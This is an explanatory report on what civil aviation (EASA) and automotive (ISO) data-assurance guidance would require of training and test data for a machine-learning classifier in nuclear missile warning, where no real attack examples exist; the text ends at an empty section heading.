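# Dataset requirements for machine learning in nuclear attack warning, where no real attack data exist

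## The basics of missile warning and of training a classifier

Missile warning means detecting ballistic missile launches and telling a country's leaders within minutes whether the country is under attack. It relies on satellites, radars, computers that combine their signals, and crews who judge the result. A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into categories, such as "rocket launch" and "forest fire". Most modern classifiers come from machine learning, in which an algorithm derives the sorting rule from examples instead of engineers writing it.

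Civil safety guidance for aircraft and cars calls for learning assurance, the planned activities meant to show that a component trained on data is fit for a safety-related use. Much of this concerns the data. The examples have to cover the conditions of use, and their distribution has to match that of the inputs the component will receive in operation. A classifier for nuclear missile attacks could not meet this requirement in the ordinary way. The only two nuclear weapons used in war were dropped from US aircraft in August 1945, so no archive holds a real example of the attack class, the category "nuclear missile attack". *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025), written for the policy institute Chatham House, adds that few data exist even on nuclear crises short of war. It argues that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals in a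 nuclear one.

### How a classifier learns from examples

Training starts from a set of records, each with a label. In missile warning a record might be a few minutes of infrared measurements from one satellite, and its label the cause that analysts later established: a space launch, a short-range missile, a wildfire. The model is a mathematical function f(x; θ) that takes a record x and returns a score for each category. The symbol θ stands for a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters. Training looks for the parameters that make the average error over all n labelled examples as small as possible:

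minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label of record xᵢ, and the loss L grows as the model's scores differ more from that label. The training algorithm reduces the loss by making many small corrections to the parameters θ. The trained model then applies these parameters to new records, a step called inference.

If the examples contain no attack, no term in the sum penalises the model for failing to recognise one. With the usual loss functions, giving "attack" a low score also reduces every term.

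Developers divide their labelled records into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training data. They use the validation data to choose between candidate models and to set values such as the score at which the system raises an alert. Because they pick whatever does best on the validation data, the winning model's score on that data overstates its performance. They therefore keep a third set, the test data, unused until the end and measure the finished model on that. Records of the same event must all go into the same set. If two satellites record the same launch, and one record is used for training and the other for testing, the test partly measures how well the model has memorized that launch.

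The most important test results for a warning system are the miss rate, which is the share of real attacks that the classifier fails to recognise, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless events that it mistakes for attacks. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. Testers can calculate a false-alarm rate from a test set without attacks, but not a miss rate.

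Engineers specify how ordinary software should behave in written requirements, for instance that the program must report a launch when a heat source brightens and moves in a certain way. A programmer turns each requirement into code, and an inspector can trace the code back to the requirement. *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024), calls such rule-based systems predictable and transparent, though their rules need constant updating to cope with new situations. With a learned component, developers can still write down the result they want, but the component learns the rule that produces it from training examples. If the training data omit a kind of event or contain a wrong label, the fault resembles a missing or mistaken requirement, but inspecting the code would not reveal it. Civil guidance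 therefore extends the inspection to the data. It also asks developers to define an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work, so that they can compare the data with it.

### From launch to decision

The first sign of a missile launch is the infrared glow of the rocket's exhaust. In 1970, the United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite into an orbit that keeps pace with the Earth's rotation, to watch for this glow. According to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026), these satellites detected missile launches in Iraq during the 1991 war, and their sensors also picked up forest fires and volcanic eruptions. Even the first step of missile warning therefore involves telling one source of heat from another. The US Space Force, the military branch that runs the system, retired the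 last two of these satellites in September 2026. The newer Space-Based Infrared System remains, and further constellations in lower orbits are due to join it.

A missile's motor burns for only a few minutes. Once it stops, the bright plume disappears, and ground radars detect the missile when it climbs above their horizon. They measure its position and speed, which computers use to calculate the rest of its path. Mission Delta 4, the Space Force unit responsible for missile warning, uses three constellations of infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to Space Operations Command's fact sheet *Mission Delta 4*, which predates the September retirement.

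Colonel Robert Davis, then responsible for buying the Space Force's warning satellites, said at an Air & Space Forces Association panel that the service deliberately keeps its satellite networks separate and combines their messages in ground software (AFA, *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats*, 2025). According to the same transcript, the Space Development Agency, which is building one of the new networks, plans to launch new capability every two years, on satellites that last about five. A classifier trained on records from one generation of satellites would soon be applied to records from the next, whose sensors, Davis said, are sensitive enough to show things nobody has seen before.

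Crews then assess what the computers display. Reporters visiting the operations room at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado for the BBC's *'Sparring in space'* heard someone shout about a launch from Yemen and the rest of the crew repeat it. The crew can follow a missile from its launch site to its likely point of impact. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of one of these operators, describes timelines shrinking from minutes to seconds as tracks begin to fill the screens.

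The warning goes to commanders and, if the missiles seem to threaten the country itself, to its political leaders. An intercontinental missile can reach a target anywhere in the world in less than 30 minutes, according to *Bolt Out of the Blue* (2018), a War on the Rocks commentary by Frank Nuño, a naval officer with experience in nuclear command and control, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on sensors that detect nuclear explosions. Detection, confirmation and assessment take up part of that time, and the leaders have the rest to decide on a response.

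The same commentary describes how the United States checks an attack warning against two independent sources of information that work on different physical principles, a safeguard specialists call dual phenomenology. Sunlight on clouds can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it returns no radar echo, and a fault in a radar's computer produces no heat for a satellite to detect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two sensors gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, from unrelated causes. Both will give one on the same day only about once in a million days. Requiring both sensors to agree also raises the miss rate. If each sensor catches 95 of 100 real launches, and the system reports only what both have detected, it catches about 90. Nuño and Standley complain of this effect in the detection of nuclear explosions, where insiders speak of "the silent sensor syndrome",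 meaning that the more sensors must agree, the more likely the system is to miss a real event.

The gain depends entirely on the two sources being independent. A single learned model that combined both streams into one assessment could undermine that independence, because one flaw could distort its interpretation of both.

### Four tasks for a learned component

A learned component could be used at several points in this sequence. The tasks differ in difficulty and in how anyone could later check the answer, which determines whether labelled examples can exist.

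The narrowest task is detecting a launch. The input is heat detected from orbit, there are few categories, and other evidence normally confirms or rules out a launch soon afterwards. Identifying the missile type is harder. The classifier has to infer which known design a missile is from how it burns and flies, and there are no training examples for a design that has never flown in view of the sensors.

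A third task is estimating the size and targets of a raid, which is a group of missiles that arrive together. The component would have to separate objects that fly close to one another, count them and project each path to the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* quotes Space Force general Douglas Schiess as saying that an Iranian strike had shown the need to track many missiles at once. Impacts on the ground eventually provide the labels, but only for conventional raids.

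Judging whether the raid is a nuclear attack is a different kind of task, and is part of attack assessment. This means judging, after launches are detected, whether an attack is under way, who is attacking and what the targets are. Nuño and Standley illustrate the difference with an example from before the nuclear age. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American privates operating a radar in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft 137 miles away, checked their equipment for faults and reported what they had seen. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly bombers. This assessment was wrong, although the detection was correct, and the attack on Pearl Harbor began within minutes.

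Better sensors would only partly close this gap. Two War on the Rocks contributors note that a long-range missile can also carry a conventional warhead, so an incoming track does not by itself show that a nuclear war has begun. Only a nuclear detonation would be unambiguous, and it comes too late for a warning. Until then, the judgement depends partly on context that infrared and radar records do not contain. Messmer points to the history and strategic culture of the states involved, and she recalls the Soviet officer who dismissed a false alarm in 1983 partly because five missiles seemed too few for an American attack. To train a component to make this judgement, developers would need examples that include such context, with labels that only a nuclear war could confirm.

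### The public record on AI in missile warning

Governments disclose little about their early-warning systems. SIPRI describes the existing ones as rule-based systems that identify a ballistic missile's launch and trajectory from sensor data and pass the result to human operators, who validate it. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the research organisation CNA for the US State Department, reached a compatible view from open sources in English, Russian and Mandarin. The researchers were certain that the United States had used "classic AI", their term for older techniques, to automate the combining of warning data, but could not tell whether it had gone further. They thought it very likely (80 to 95 per cent on their scale) that Russia was working to add AI to its warning radars, and saw a roughly even chance that China was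 pursuing AI for early warning. They completed this assessment in 2022, so it deserves less weight as time passes.

Newer evidence is available for the United States, mostly about the processing of infrared data. On 23 September 2025, a squadron at Buckley accepted the second delivery of FORGE for operations. FORGE is the ground software intended for both current and upcoming warning satellites. Its contractor, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says the processing lets the system detect fainter missiles sooner and track them for longer. Space Operations Command describes the same delivery in terms of speed, accuracy and automation, and does not mention AI. SciTec has commercial reasons to use the term and the command may have reasons to avoid it, so the two accounts are not enough to establish which functions use machine learning. If SciTec's claim is accurate, SIPRI's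 description no longer fits the American system completely. SciTec describes only the detection and tracking of missiles, however, and does not suggest that the software assesses attacks.

Contracts are further evidence of this. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's purchasing arm, gave SciTec another $259 million for the FORGE framework in April 2025. The contract-data site G2Xchange lists an Air Force contract to accelerate machine learning to prepare for the larger warning and tracking networks. Mönch's *USAF Looks to Improving Automated Target Recognition* describes an earlier contract that paid Decisive Analytics to work on machine-learning methods for detecting targets in infrared data and identifying their type, in a laboratory where developers could test on real and archived sensor records.

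That laboratory has since focused more on AI. At the 2025 panel, Davis guessed that the service was discarding 90 per cent of its infrared data. He said the first aim was to help the human operator, and deeper analysis of the data would follow. Major Ana Clark, who leads the laboratory, described a similar goal in Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps*. She wants a "virtual operator" that would sort out low-priority detections and leave the important ones to people. Her team gives companies unclassified synthetic data, which is generated by a computer model and not recorded from real events, so that they can develop their algorithms.

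*The Guardian's Edge*, an official Space Systems Command text from March 2026, says that AI "could" identify a missile's type for a warning unit. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) leaves out the "could" and lists such systems as examples of mission-specific AI. This makes them sound as if they were already in use, which the official wording does not support.

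The most recent plan on record is also the most ambitious. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for software to combine satellite imagery, radar, video and classified intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) reports that the unit wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two, and alerts with confidence scores. Some of those alerts could feed automated workflows as well as human analysts. The request covers detecting and characterising events and attributing them to whoever is responsible, which is already part of attack assessment. The request does not include judging whether a nuclear attack is under way, and none of the official statements and contracts described above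 assigns that task to a learned component.

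## What aviation guidance requires of training and test data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft and aviation equipment for use in the European Union. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, to tell companies what evidence it expects to ask for before approving a component trained on data. A Level 1 system assists a person, and a Level 2 system shares decisions or actions with one. A classifier that only alerted a missile-warning crew would be Level 1.

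The Concept Paper has no legal force, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. Each objective sets a task for the applicant (the company seeking approval) and has a code such as DM-01, where DM stands for data management. For most objectives, EASA also lists "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept as proof but may still revise. Some of the strictest data requirements appear only in these lists.

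### Defining the conditions of use

Before any data are collected, the applicant describes the operating conditions of the whole system and derives from them the ODD of the learned component (DA-03). The ODD lists parameters, each with a range and a distribution, meaning how often its values occur. Some parameters, such as the weather, come directly from the system's operating conditions. Others concern only the component's sensors, such as the contrast of a camera or the blur that vibration causes in its images.

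The component's ranges can be narrower than the system's. For example, an aircraft may fly in snow even though its vision component is meant only for clear weather. The range of one parameter can also depend on the value of another. For an infrared satellite, the possible heights of the sun above the horizon depend on the latitude and the season.

Developers can check a dataset only against the parameters on this list, so they can miss a record that is unusual in some other way. In EASA's definitions, an edge case has a rare value on one parameter, and a corner case has rare values on two or more at once. An outlier lies outside the range of at least one parameter, so a simple range check finds it. A "novelty" lies inside every listed range, but would fall outside the ODD if the engineers had listed a parameter that they overlooked. Suppose the developers of a launch detector left out the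 age of the sensor. An image from a worn sensor, nine years in orbit, would look like an ordinary image from within the ODD, and no count over the listed parameters would reveal that the training data contained nothing like it.

To prevent this, EASA expects specialists in the surrounding system and in the learned component to review the parameters, their ranges and their dependencies (DA-07). Their review is limited by what they know about the conditions the component will meet.

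### From written requirements to three datasets

The applicant next writes the data quality requirements, which are the checkable properties that the data must have (DA-04). They cover the data's relevance, format, accuracy and resolution, how annotators assign labels, and protection against corruption in storage or transmission. The applicant must also be able to trace each item from its origin through every processing step. EASA's list ends with the completeness and representativeness of the datasets and the independence of the training, validation and test data from one another. For a launch detector, a data quality requirement might be that every label is based on evidence other than the image it describes.

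The applicant then collects data according to the ODD and these requirements (DM-01). If the data are incomplete or unrepresentative, EASA lets the applicant alter existing records, for example by rotating or cropping images, or add synthetic data from computer models and virtual sensors. The wording implies that some real data already exist. EASA is stricter about the test set, which should ideally come from real data, with synthetic examples where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of an aircraft's flight envelope (the speeds and altitudes at which it can safely fly).

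The one exception is a surrogate model, a learned component that imitates an existing calculation, usually because the original is too slow or too large for the aircraft's computer. Its test data may consist entirely of output from a high-fidelity model, because the original calculation supplies the right answer for any input. The exception does not cover a classifier for nuclear attacks, because there is no trusted calculation of what an attack looks like for it to imitate.

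Labelling and cleaning can introduce errors. EASA lists mistakes by annotators, the removal of genuine data wrongly treated as outliers, and reliance on a single source. It also warns of bias when the development data come from one camera and the system operates with another. American missile warning faces this problem with each new generation of satellites.

Finally, the applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets (DM-06). EASA calls two datasets independent if they share no data and have "a certain level of statistical independence". It may tolerate some overlap for low-criticality components, but for safety-related uses it expects the test set to share no data points with the other two.

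A test set can also lose its independence through use. If a test exposes a weakness and the developers correct the data or the training in response, they may need a new test set. This is an inconvenience for a company that can record another thousand landings, but where real events are rare, every failed test uses up examples that the developers may be unable to replace.

### Measuring completeness

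Throughout this process, the applicant must verify the data against the requirements (DM-07). EASA defines a dataset as complete if it "sufficiently" covers the entire ODD, and lets the applicant's own data quality requirements determine what is sufficient. An applicant could therefore achieve completeness easily by defining a narrow ODD or setting a low minimum. The review of the ODD and EASA's scrutiny are supposed to prevent this.

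One way to measure coverage is to divide the range of each parameter into intervals and count the records in each combination of intervals. With two parameters, the combinations form squares on a grid, with three, cubes, and with more, what EASA calls hypercubes. An empty hypercube means the dataset has no example of that combination of conditions.

The number of hypercubes grows very quickly as parameters are added. A launch detector might have six parameters: latitude, season, time of day, cloud cover, the satellite's viewing angle and the brightness of the heat source. With ten intervals each, they form 10⁶, or 1,000,000, hypercubes. For the final verification of the trained model, EASA anticipates a less demanding evaluation of its performance, "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" (LM-16), but does not define the phrase further. In software testing, pair coverage means that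 every value of one parameter occurs at least once with every value of every other. Six parameters form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, for a total of 1,500.

The table shows how much this reduces the amount of data needed. The last column gives the number of records at which the chance of leaving any cell empty drops to about 5 per cent, assuming that records fall evenly and independently over the intervals.

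| Combinations that the records must cover | Cells | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each interval of each parameter | 60 | about 70 |
| Each pair of parameters | 1,500 | about 1,030 |
| Each group of three parameters | 20,000 | about 12,900 |
| All six parameters together | 1,000,000 | about 16.8 million |

Pair coverage is feasible because each record fills 15 pair-cells at once. Real records cluster, so developers would need more than the table suggests. But a few thousand well-chosen records is a realistic target, unlike 17 million evenly spread ones. Some combinations are physically impossible, and developers can exclude them from the count.

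Pair coverage leaves almost all of the ODD empty. A dataset of 1,030 records can fill at most 1,030 of the million full combinations, about 0.1 per cent. Software testers accept this because many programming faults appear when just one or two parameters take particular values. But a learned model may be wrong in a region defined by a combination of several parameters. For example, whether sunlight glints off a high cloud towards a satellite depends on the season, the hour, the viewing angle and the cloud cover together, so a dataset could cover every pair of their values without containing a glint.

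EASA asks applicants to judge completeness against the component's requirements as well as the ODD, so for a classifier they would have to count the records in each cell separately for each category it must recognise. Otherwise, a cell with 500 records of wildfires and none of rocket launches would look well covered.

Images have too many properties for a grid of this kind. EASA notes, for example, that nobody could codify every possible background of a picture. It suggests principal component analysis, which reduces many measurements to the two or three combinations that vary most, so that people can view the dataset as a plot. Empty areas may indicate missing examples, and dense clusters may indicate too many of one kind. However, the plot shows gaps only in the directions in which the existing data already vary, so it does not show where a wholly missing category should be.

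### Measuring representativeness

EASA defines a dataset as representative when the distribution of its key characteristics is similar to that of the inputs in the intended application. This requirement can conflict with completeness. A dataset with ten records in every hypercube is complete, but it is unrepresentative if most operational inputs fall into a few hypercubes. A representative dataset contains few examples of rare events. If a dangerous condition occurs once in 100,000 inputs, a million representative records will include only about ten cases of it. Developers can partly reconcile the two requirements by measuring the error in each hypercube separately, then weighting each error by how often operational inputs fall into that hypercube.

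For simple parameters such as altitude or time of day, EASA refers to standard goodness-of-fit tests. The chi-square test compares the number of records observed in each category, O, with the number expected, E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose that developers expect launches to be spread evenly over the year, but their 400 records fall into the four seasons as 130, 110, 90 and 70. The expected count is 100 per season, so χ² is 20. With four categories, chance alone would produce a value above 7.8 only about 5 per cent of the time, so the dataset fails the test. If the developers had only 40 records, split 13, 11, 9 and 7, χ² would be 2 and the dataset would pass, although the proportions are the same. Small datasets pass such tests more easily, so a pass is weaker evidence when data are scarce.

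The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test applies to continuous quantities. For every value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in the dataset with the share expected in operation, and its statistic is the largest difference. If 70 per cent of the training images but only 50 per cent of operational images are at or below some level of brightness, the statistic is at least 0.2. EASA wants applicants to set the requirements for choosing a test before they use it, so that they cannot try several and report one that the data happened to pass.

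Both tests need something to compare the dataset with, either a known distribution or a sample from operation. EASA says that getting reliable information about distributions in the ODD is one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness. It concludes that applicants must assess completeness case by case, using several methods and, in most cases, extensive expert judgement. An airline can record more flights to get this information. Missile-warning services have years of records, but these show only how often launches, fires and reflections occur in peacetime.

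For images and other complex data, EASA describes a distribution discriminator, an idea from its earlier work with the company Daedalean. The discriminator is a function that takes a dataset and returns the probability that it comes from the operating distribution. Testers check that the discriminator returns a high probability for data they know to be in distribution and a low one for data they know to be out of distribution. The data need no labels, so the check takes little work. But the testers must already have data from the operating distribution, and a discriminator that rejects one kind of out-of-distribution data may still accept another.

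Other methods assess the data only partially. An entropy-based analysis can identify regions of the data so complex that they probably contain too few examples. A similarity analysis compares two datasets, such as the training and test sets, sample by sample. It can show that they resemble each other, but both could be missing the same cases.

Any mathematical guarantee of future performance also depends on representativeness. EASA asks for a generalisation bound (LM-04), a limit on how far the error in operation can differ from the error measured in development. One classical form holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of training data:

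gap < √( [d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d, the VC dimension, measures how complex a rule the chosen type of model can learn. With a million examples, a d of 10,000 and a δ of 0.01, the gap could be as large as 0.23. A model that was wrong on 1 per cent of its training data might then be wrong on 24 per cent of new inputs. Large neural networks usually have a far higher d, and EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of training data. It points to bounds calculated from a large test set, which do not depend on the complexity of the model. Both kinds of bound are guaranteed only for new inputs from the same distribution as the examples.

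### In what sense a dataset is certified

Once the trained model has passed its tests on the hardware that will run it, the applicant checks the data again (DM-08). The applicant reconsiders whether the ODD was right, confirms that all three data sets meet their requirements, and verifies that the test set is sufficiently complete and representative across the whole ODD. This check comes late because training can reveal that a parameter was missing or that the model is weak in some part of the ODD.

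The data also come under configuration management, which aviation applies to drawings and source code (CM-01). EASA anticipates that applicants will treat the collected data, the three final datasets and the tools that transformed the data as configuration items, each with an identity and a version. Correcting a wrong label requires change control and produces a new version of the dataset. The applicant must archive the old version and be able to reproduce the steps that led from it to the new one. If a component failed in service, investigators could then identify exactly which examples were used to develop it.

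A dataset that has gone through this process has written requirements, an audit trail and a controlled version, and an authority may inspect it. However, EASA approves products and organisations, and the Concept Paper does not provide for a dataset certificate that remains valid elsewhere. The dataset is evidence for one component in one ODD. If another company wants to reuse the trained model, EASA asks it to assess whether the two ODDs are compatible (RU-01). Configuration control of datasets and coverage of parameter pairs are only anticipated means of compliance, so an applicant could propose another way of meeting the same objectives.

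Good data management also does not make a component acceptable for every function. Aviation grades components by the harm their failure could cause, and the highest grade, development assurance level A, is for failures that could destroy an aircraft. EASA will initially refuse learned components that contain items at level A or B, citing its limited experience and the lack of some means of compliance. The scale applies only to aviation, but a false warning of nuclear attack could kill more people than any air accident. On a comparable scale, a component that judged whether an attack was under way would be at the top, and EASA's present policy would exclude it regardless of its data.

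Under the Concept Paper, EASA may accept an additional layer of protection when an applicant cannot fully meet the learning assurance objectives for a less critical component. One example is a monitor that checks the component's output and switches to a conventional backup when the output looks wrong. Such protection can compensate for a data requirement that is only partly met, but it cannot replace the system's safety assessment, which must still establish what happens when the component misses an event or raises a false alarm.

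### What happened when researchers tried the methods

Much of what EASA proposes on completeness and representativeness comes from Machine Learning Application Approval, or MLEAP, a two-year project that ended in May 2024. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out for EASA with EU research funds. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues describe in the final report's executive summary, *MLEAP*, how the team tried the available methods on real aviation tasks.

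The first of three use cases was a system to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions, with a target of at most 10 per cent of words wrong despite background noise and French, Chinese and other accents. The second was a vision system to find dents and lightning damage on aircraft in service, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which a model learns to reproduce existing lookup tables.

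The researchers first asked what determines whether a dataset is complete and representative. They found more than fifteen "influence factors" and sorted them into technical requirements that shape the ODD, steps in the development process, and other aspects of data quality. They then reviewed more than 80 references, drew up a grid of methods that seemed applicable, and tried as many as they could. They tested each method first on a small, simple dataset to confirm that it worked as intended, then on larger datasets they knew well enough to judge whether the results were right, and finally on the aviation data.

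The methods gave usable results on tables of numbers and on images, but not on speech. The researchers dismissed few methods outright and called the outcome encouraging, though they found that most of the tools had not been designed to measure completeness or representativeness. Ideally, a method would isolate the influence factors one at a time, but none of those tested could isolate even a subset of them. The information from every method remained "fuzzy" and needed rigorous expert analysis.

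A tool may show that something is wrong with a dataset without showing what. A sparse region in a plot could result from a badly defined ODD, faulty sampling or poor labels, and an expert has to work out which. The finding that no single tool could do the job carries some weight because the consortium that reported it included a company in the Airbus group, which has an interest in methods that would let industry certify learned components.

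The project advises developers to use the ODD to decide which data to collect before training, and then to use the trained model's errors to find where the data are too thin or biased. The second step requires test examples on which the model can fail. Inspectors can photograph more dents for the damage detector, but developers of an attack classifier could not collect examples of real attacks, so they would have to rely on the experts' description of the ODD.

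### From guidance to regulation

EASA began to turn this guidance into regulation on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents the notice as detailed specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems.

Article 10 of that section requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The Concept Paper also uses the terms "representative" and "complete", but the Act qualifies them more softly and specifies no test for either. In slides on the proposed Act, EASA matches its own objectives to individual clauses, including the Article 10 duty to examine data for biases that could affect people's health and safety. Article 108 amends the regulation that governs European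 civil aviation so that future aviation rules on AI take these requirements into account.

The proposal keeps two of the Concept Paper's restrictions. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will at first limit how critical AI systems may be and will prevent continuous learning in safety-related ones. A model that kept learning in service would move further from the datasets its approval was based on.

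Consultation on the notice was due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to the regulations of each branch of aviation. The second notice was not listed in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May 2026. EASA's (2026) overview for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities also omits it and still describes the first notice as a proposal.

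The Concept Paper is also changing. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, and to Level 3 systems, which can operate with no person present. In September EASA still called it "proposed", so Issue 02 remains the latest final version.

An industry standard is also in preparation. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation equipment, and the American engineering body SAE are writing it through a joint working group on machine learning. The standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983, was still a draft in 2025. EASA intends to refine its means of compliance for the data quality requirements as the group's work progresses.

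None of these rules apply to missile warning. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and EASA's authority covers civil aviation. A defence ministry could adopt the same objectives voluntarily, but it would also need an independent body to take EASA's role and reject inadequate submissions, because applicants define their own ODD and decide how much coverage is sufficient.

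## What automotive standards require of training and test data

Carmakers also have to show that a learned component can handle events that are rare in ordinary data, such as a child running out in front of a car. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) apply, and each deals with a different source of danger.

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken circuit or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any such fault. ISO (2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that misclassifies a road sign as a car ahead and brakes on a motorway. The weakness that allows the error is a "functional insufficiency", and the circumstances that expose it are a "triggering condition". An infrared satellite that misclassified sunlit clouds as a rocket plume would fail in the same way.

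ISO/PAS 8800, released in December 2024, adapts both standards to components that use AI. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, which covers only functions that depend on sensing and interpreting a situation. For example, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) uses only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 for a model that estimates a battery's charge, because the model has no complex sensors.

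ISO (2024) says it cannot set detailed requirements for an acceptable level of risk because the uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Developers must write an assurance argument, a structured case that links each safety claim to evidence. As under EASA's guidance, they decide how much data is enough and must defend that decision.

The document is a "publicly available specification", a step below a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and is preparing a full standard in several parts. Work on a companion report about applying the specification began in June, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

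### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four areas by whether developers know of them and whether the system would behave hazardously in them. If a known scenario is hazardous, developers can improve the sensors, restrict the function or hand control to the driver, and then test again. They cannot do this for hazardous scenarios they do not know of.

Engineers use testing to reduce the number of unknown hazardous scenarios. They drive on real roads in search of unfamiliar situations and run fleets of test cars for long periods. Once they find a hazardous scenario, they can address it in the design or the dataset. They can never list the scenarios they haven't found, so they have to estimate the remaining risk statistically.

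Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain this calculation using the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that brakes without cause. The developers first choose an acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk they consider reasonable. Here the system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is:

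B = M / A

With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million kilometres. The developers then work out how far test cars must drive to show that the system meets this criterion. The standard's example assumes that events follow a Poisson distribution, meaning that they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If the system braked without cause once every B kilometres on average, the chance of driving τ kilometres without seeing it happen would be:

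P(no event) = e^(−τ/B)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when τ is about 3B, or 9 million kilometres. If the test cars drive that far without an event, the developers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the system meets the criterion. If one event occurs, they need about 14 million kilometres in total.

The result holds only if the test drives resemble later use. It also assumes a constant rate, so strictly the count starts again whenever developers retrain the model. Developers of highly automated cars must consider much rarer events, such as fatal crashes, and the distances become impractical. If the benchmark is one fatal crash per 300 million kilometres, the same formula requires about 900 million kilometres of test driving.

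Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ways of reducing this effort and found that none could fully replace driving on real roads. This finding is more credible because the study's funder, a subsidiary of the car supplier Continental, would benefit from cheaper tests.

The example concerns false alarms, which testers can count during ordinary driving. The miss rate is harder to measure because testers meet few dangerous obstacles there.

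### The dataset lifecycle

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset like a physical part that developers specify, build, check and maintain. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil et al., 2025), a paper from the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes the dataset lifecycle step by step.

Developers derive dataset requirements from the AI system's safety requirements and the conditions in which it will operate. They must be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement, and each safety requirement to its dataset requirements, so that if a safety requirement changes, they can see which data to reconsider. They also check the dataset against nine properties: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data are still current), traceability and verifiability.

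In the design step, developers decide which data to record, which to simulate and which to produce by altering existing records. They also plan how to label the data and divide them into training, validation and test sets. In the implementation step, they collect, generate and label the data.

Verification checks whether the dataset meets its written requirements, and validation checks whether it suits its purpose. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of a requirement for at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images fails verification if only 9,500 have annotations. A set of 12,500 fully annotated images passes verification, but if all were taken in daylight, it should fail validation for a car that will also drive at night.

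Developers also carry out a safety analysis of the dataset during the requirements, design and implementation steps. They look for possible shortcomings, work out how each could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and add countermeasures to the dataset requirements. One method, the hazard and operability study, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the dataset. "No" might lead the team to ask what would happen if the dataset contained no pedestrians at night. Another method, fault tree analysis, works backwards from an accident to possible causes in the data. Both methods are limited by what the analysts know, as are the expert reviews that EASA expects.

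After release, developers maintain the dataset as roads, vehicles and sensors change. They monitor whether incoming data have begun to differ from the training data and add examples where necessary.

### How datasets fail

The Qualcomm paper describes several ways a dataset can make a system unsafe. The simplest is a gap in coverage, such as too few images of obstacles close to the car. Harmless sights that resemble dangerous ones can also cause errors. For example, camera systems are known to mistake shadows for obstacles, so the paper recommends adding both real and simulated examples of such shadows.

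Developers often compress images to save space, which may remove details that matter only in rare cases. The system could then become worse at recognising a partly hidden pedestrian, for example, while its average performance stayed the same. The recommended check is to compare models trained on the original and compressed data, and to test them separately on rare, safety-critical scenes.

Leakage, a lack of independence between the training and test sets, is harder to notice. It can occur when successive frames of one video, or separate drives along the same street, are split between the two sets. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets used to train cars to map roads. The datasets' training and test sets often covered the same places, and measured performance dropped significantly when the researchers separated the sets geographically.

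The study also checked the published descriptions of three widely used driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, for evidence of the nine properties. All three descriptions documented integrity and traceability well, but offered only partial evidence of completeness and representativeness. Those for nuScenes and Waymo contained no evidence of independence. The datasets are not necessarily flawed, since their creators may have made checks they did not publish, but a carmaker could not use the published descriptions alone as safety evidence.

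### A worked example: detecting stop signs

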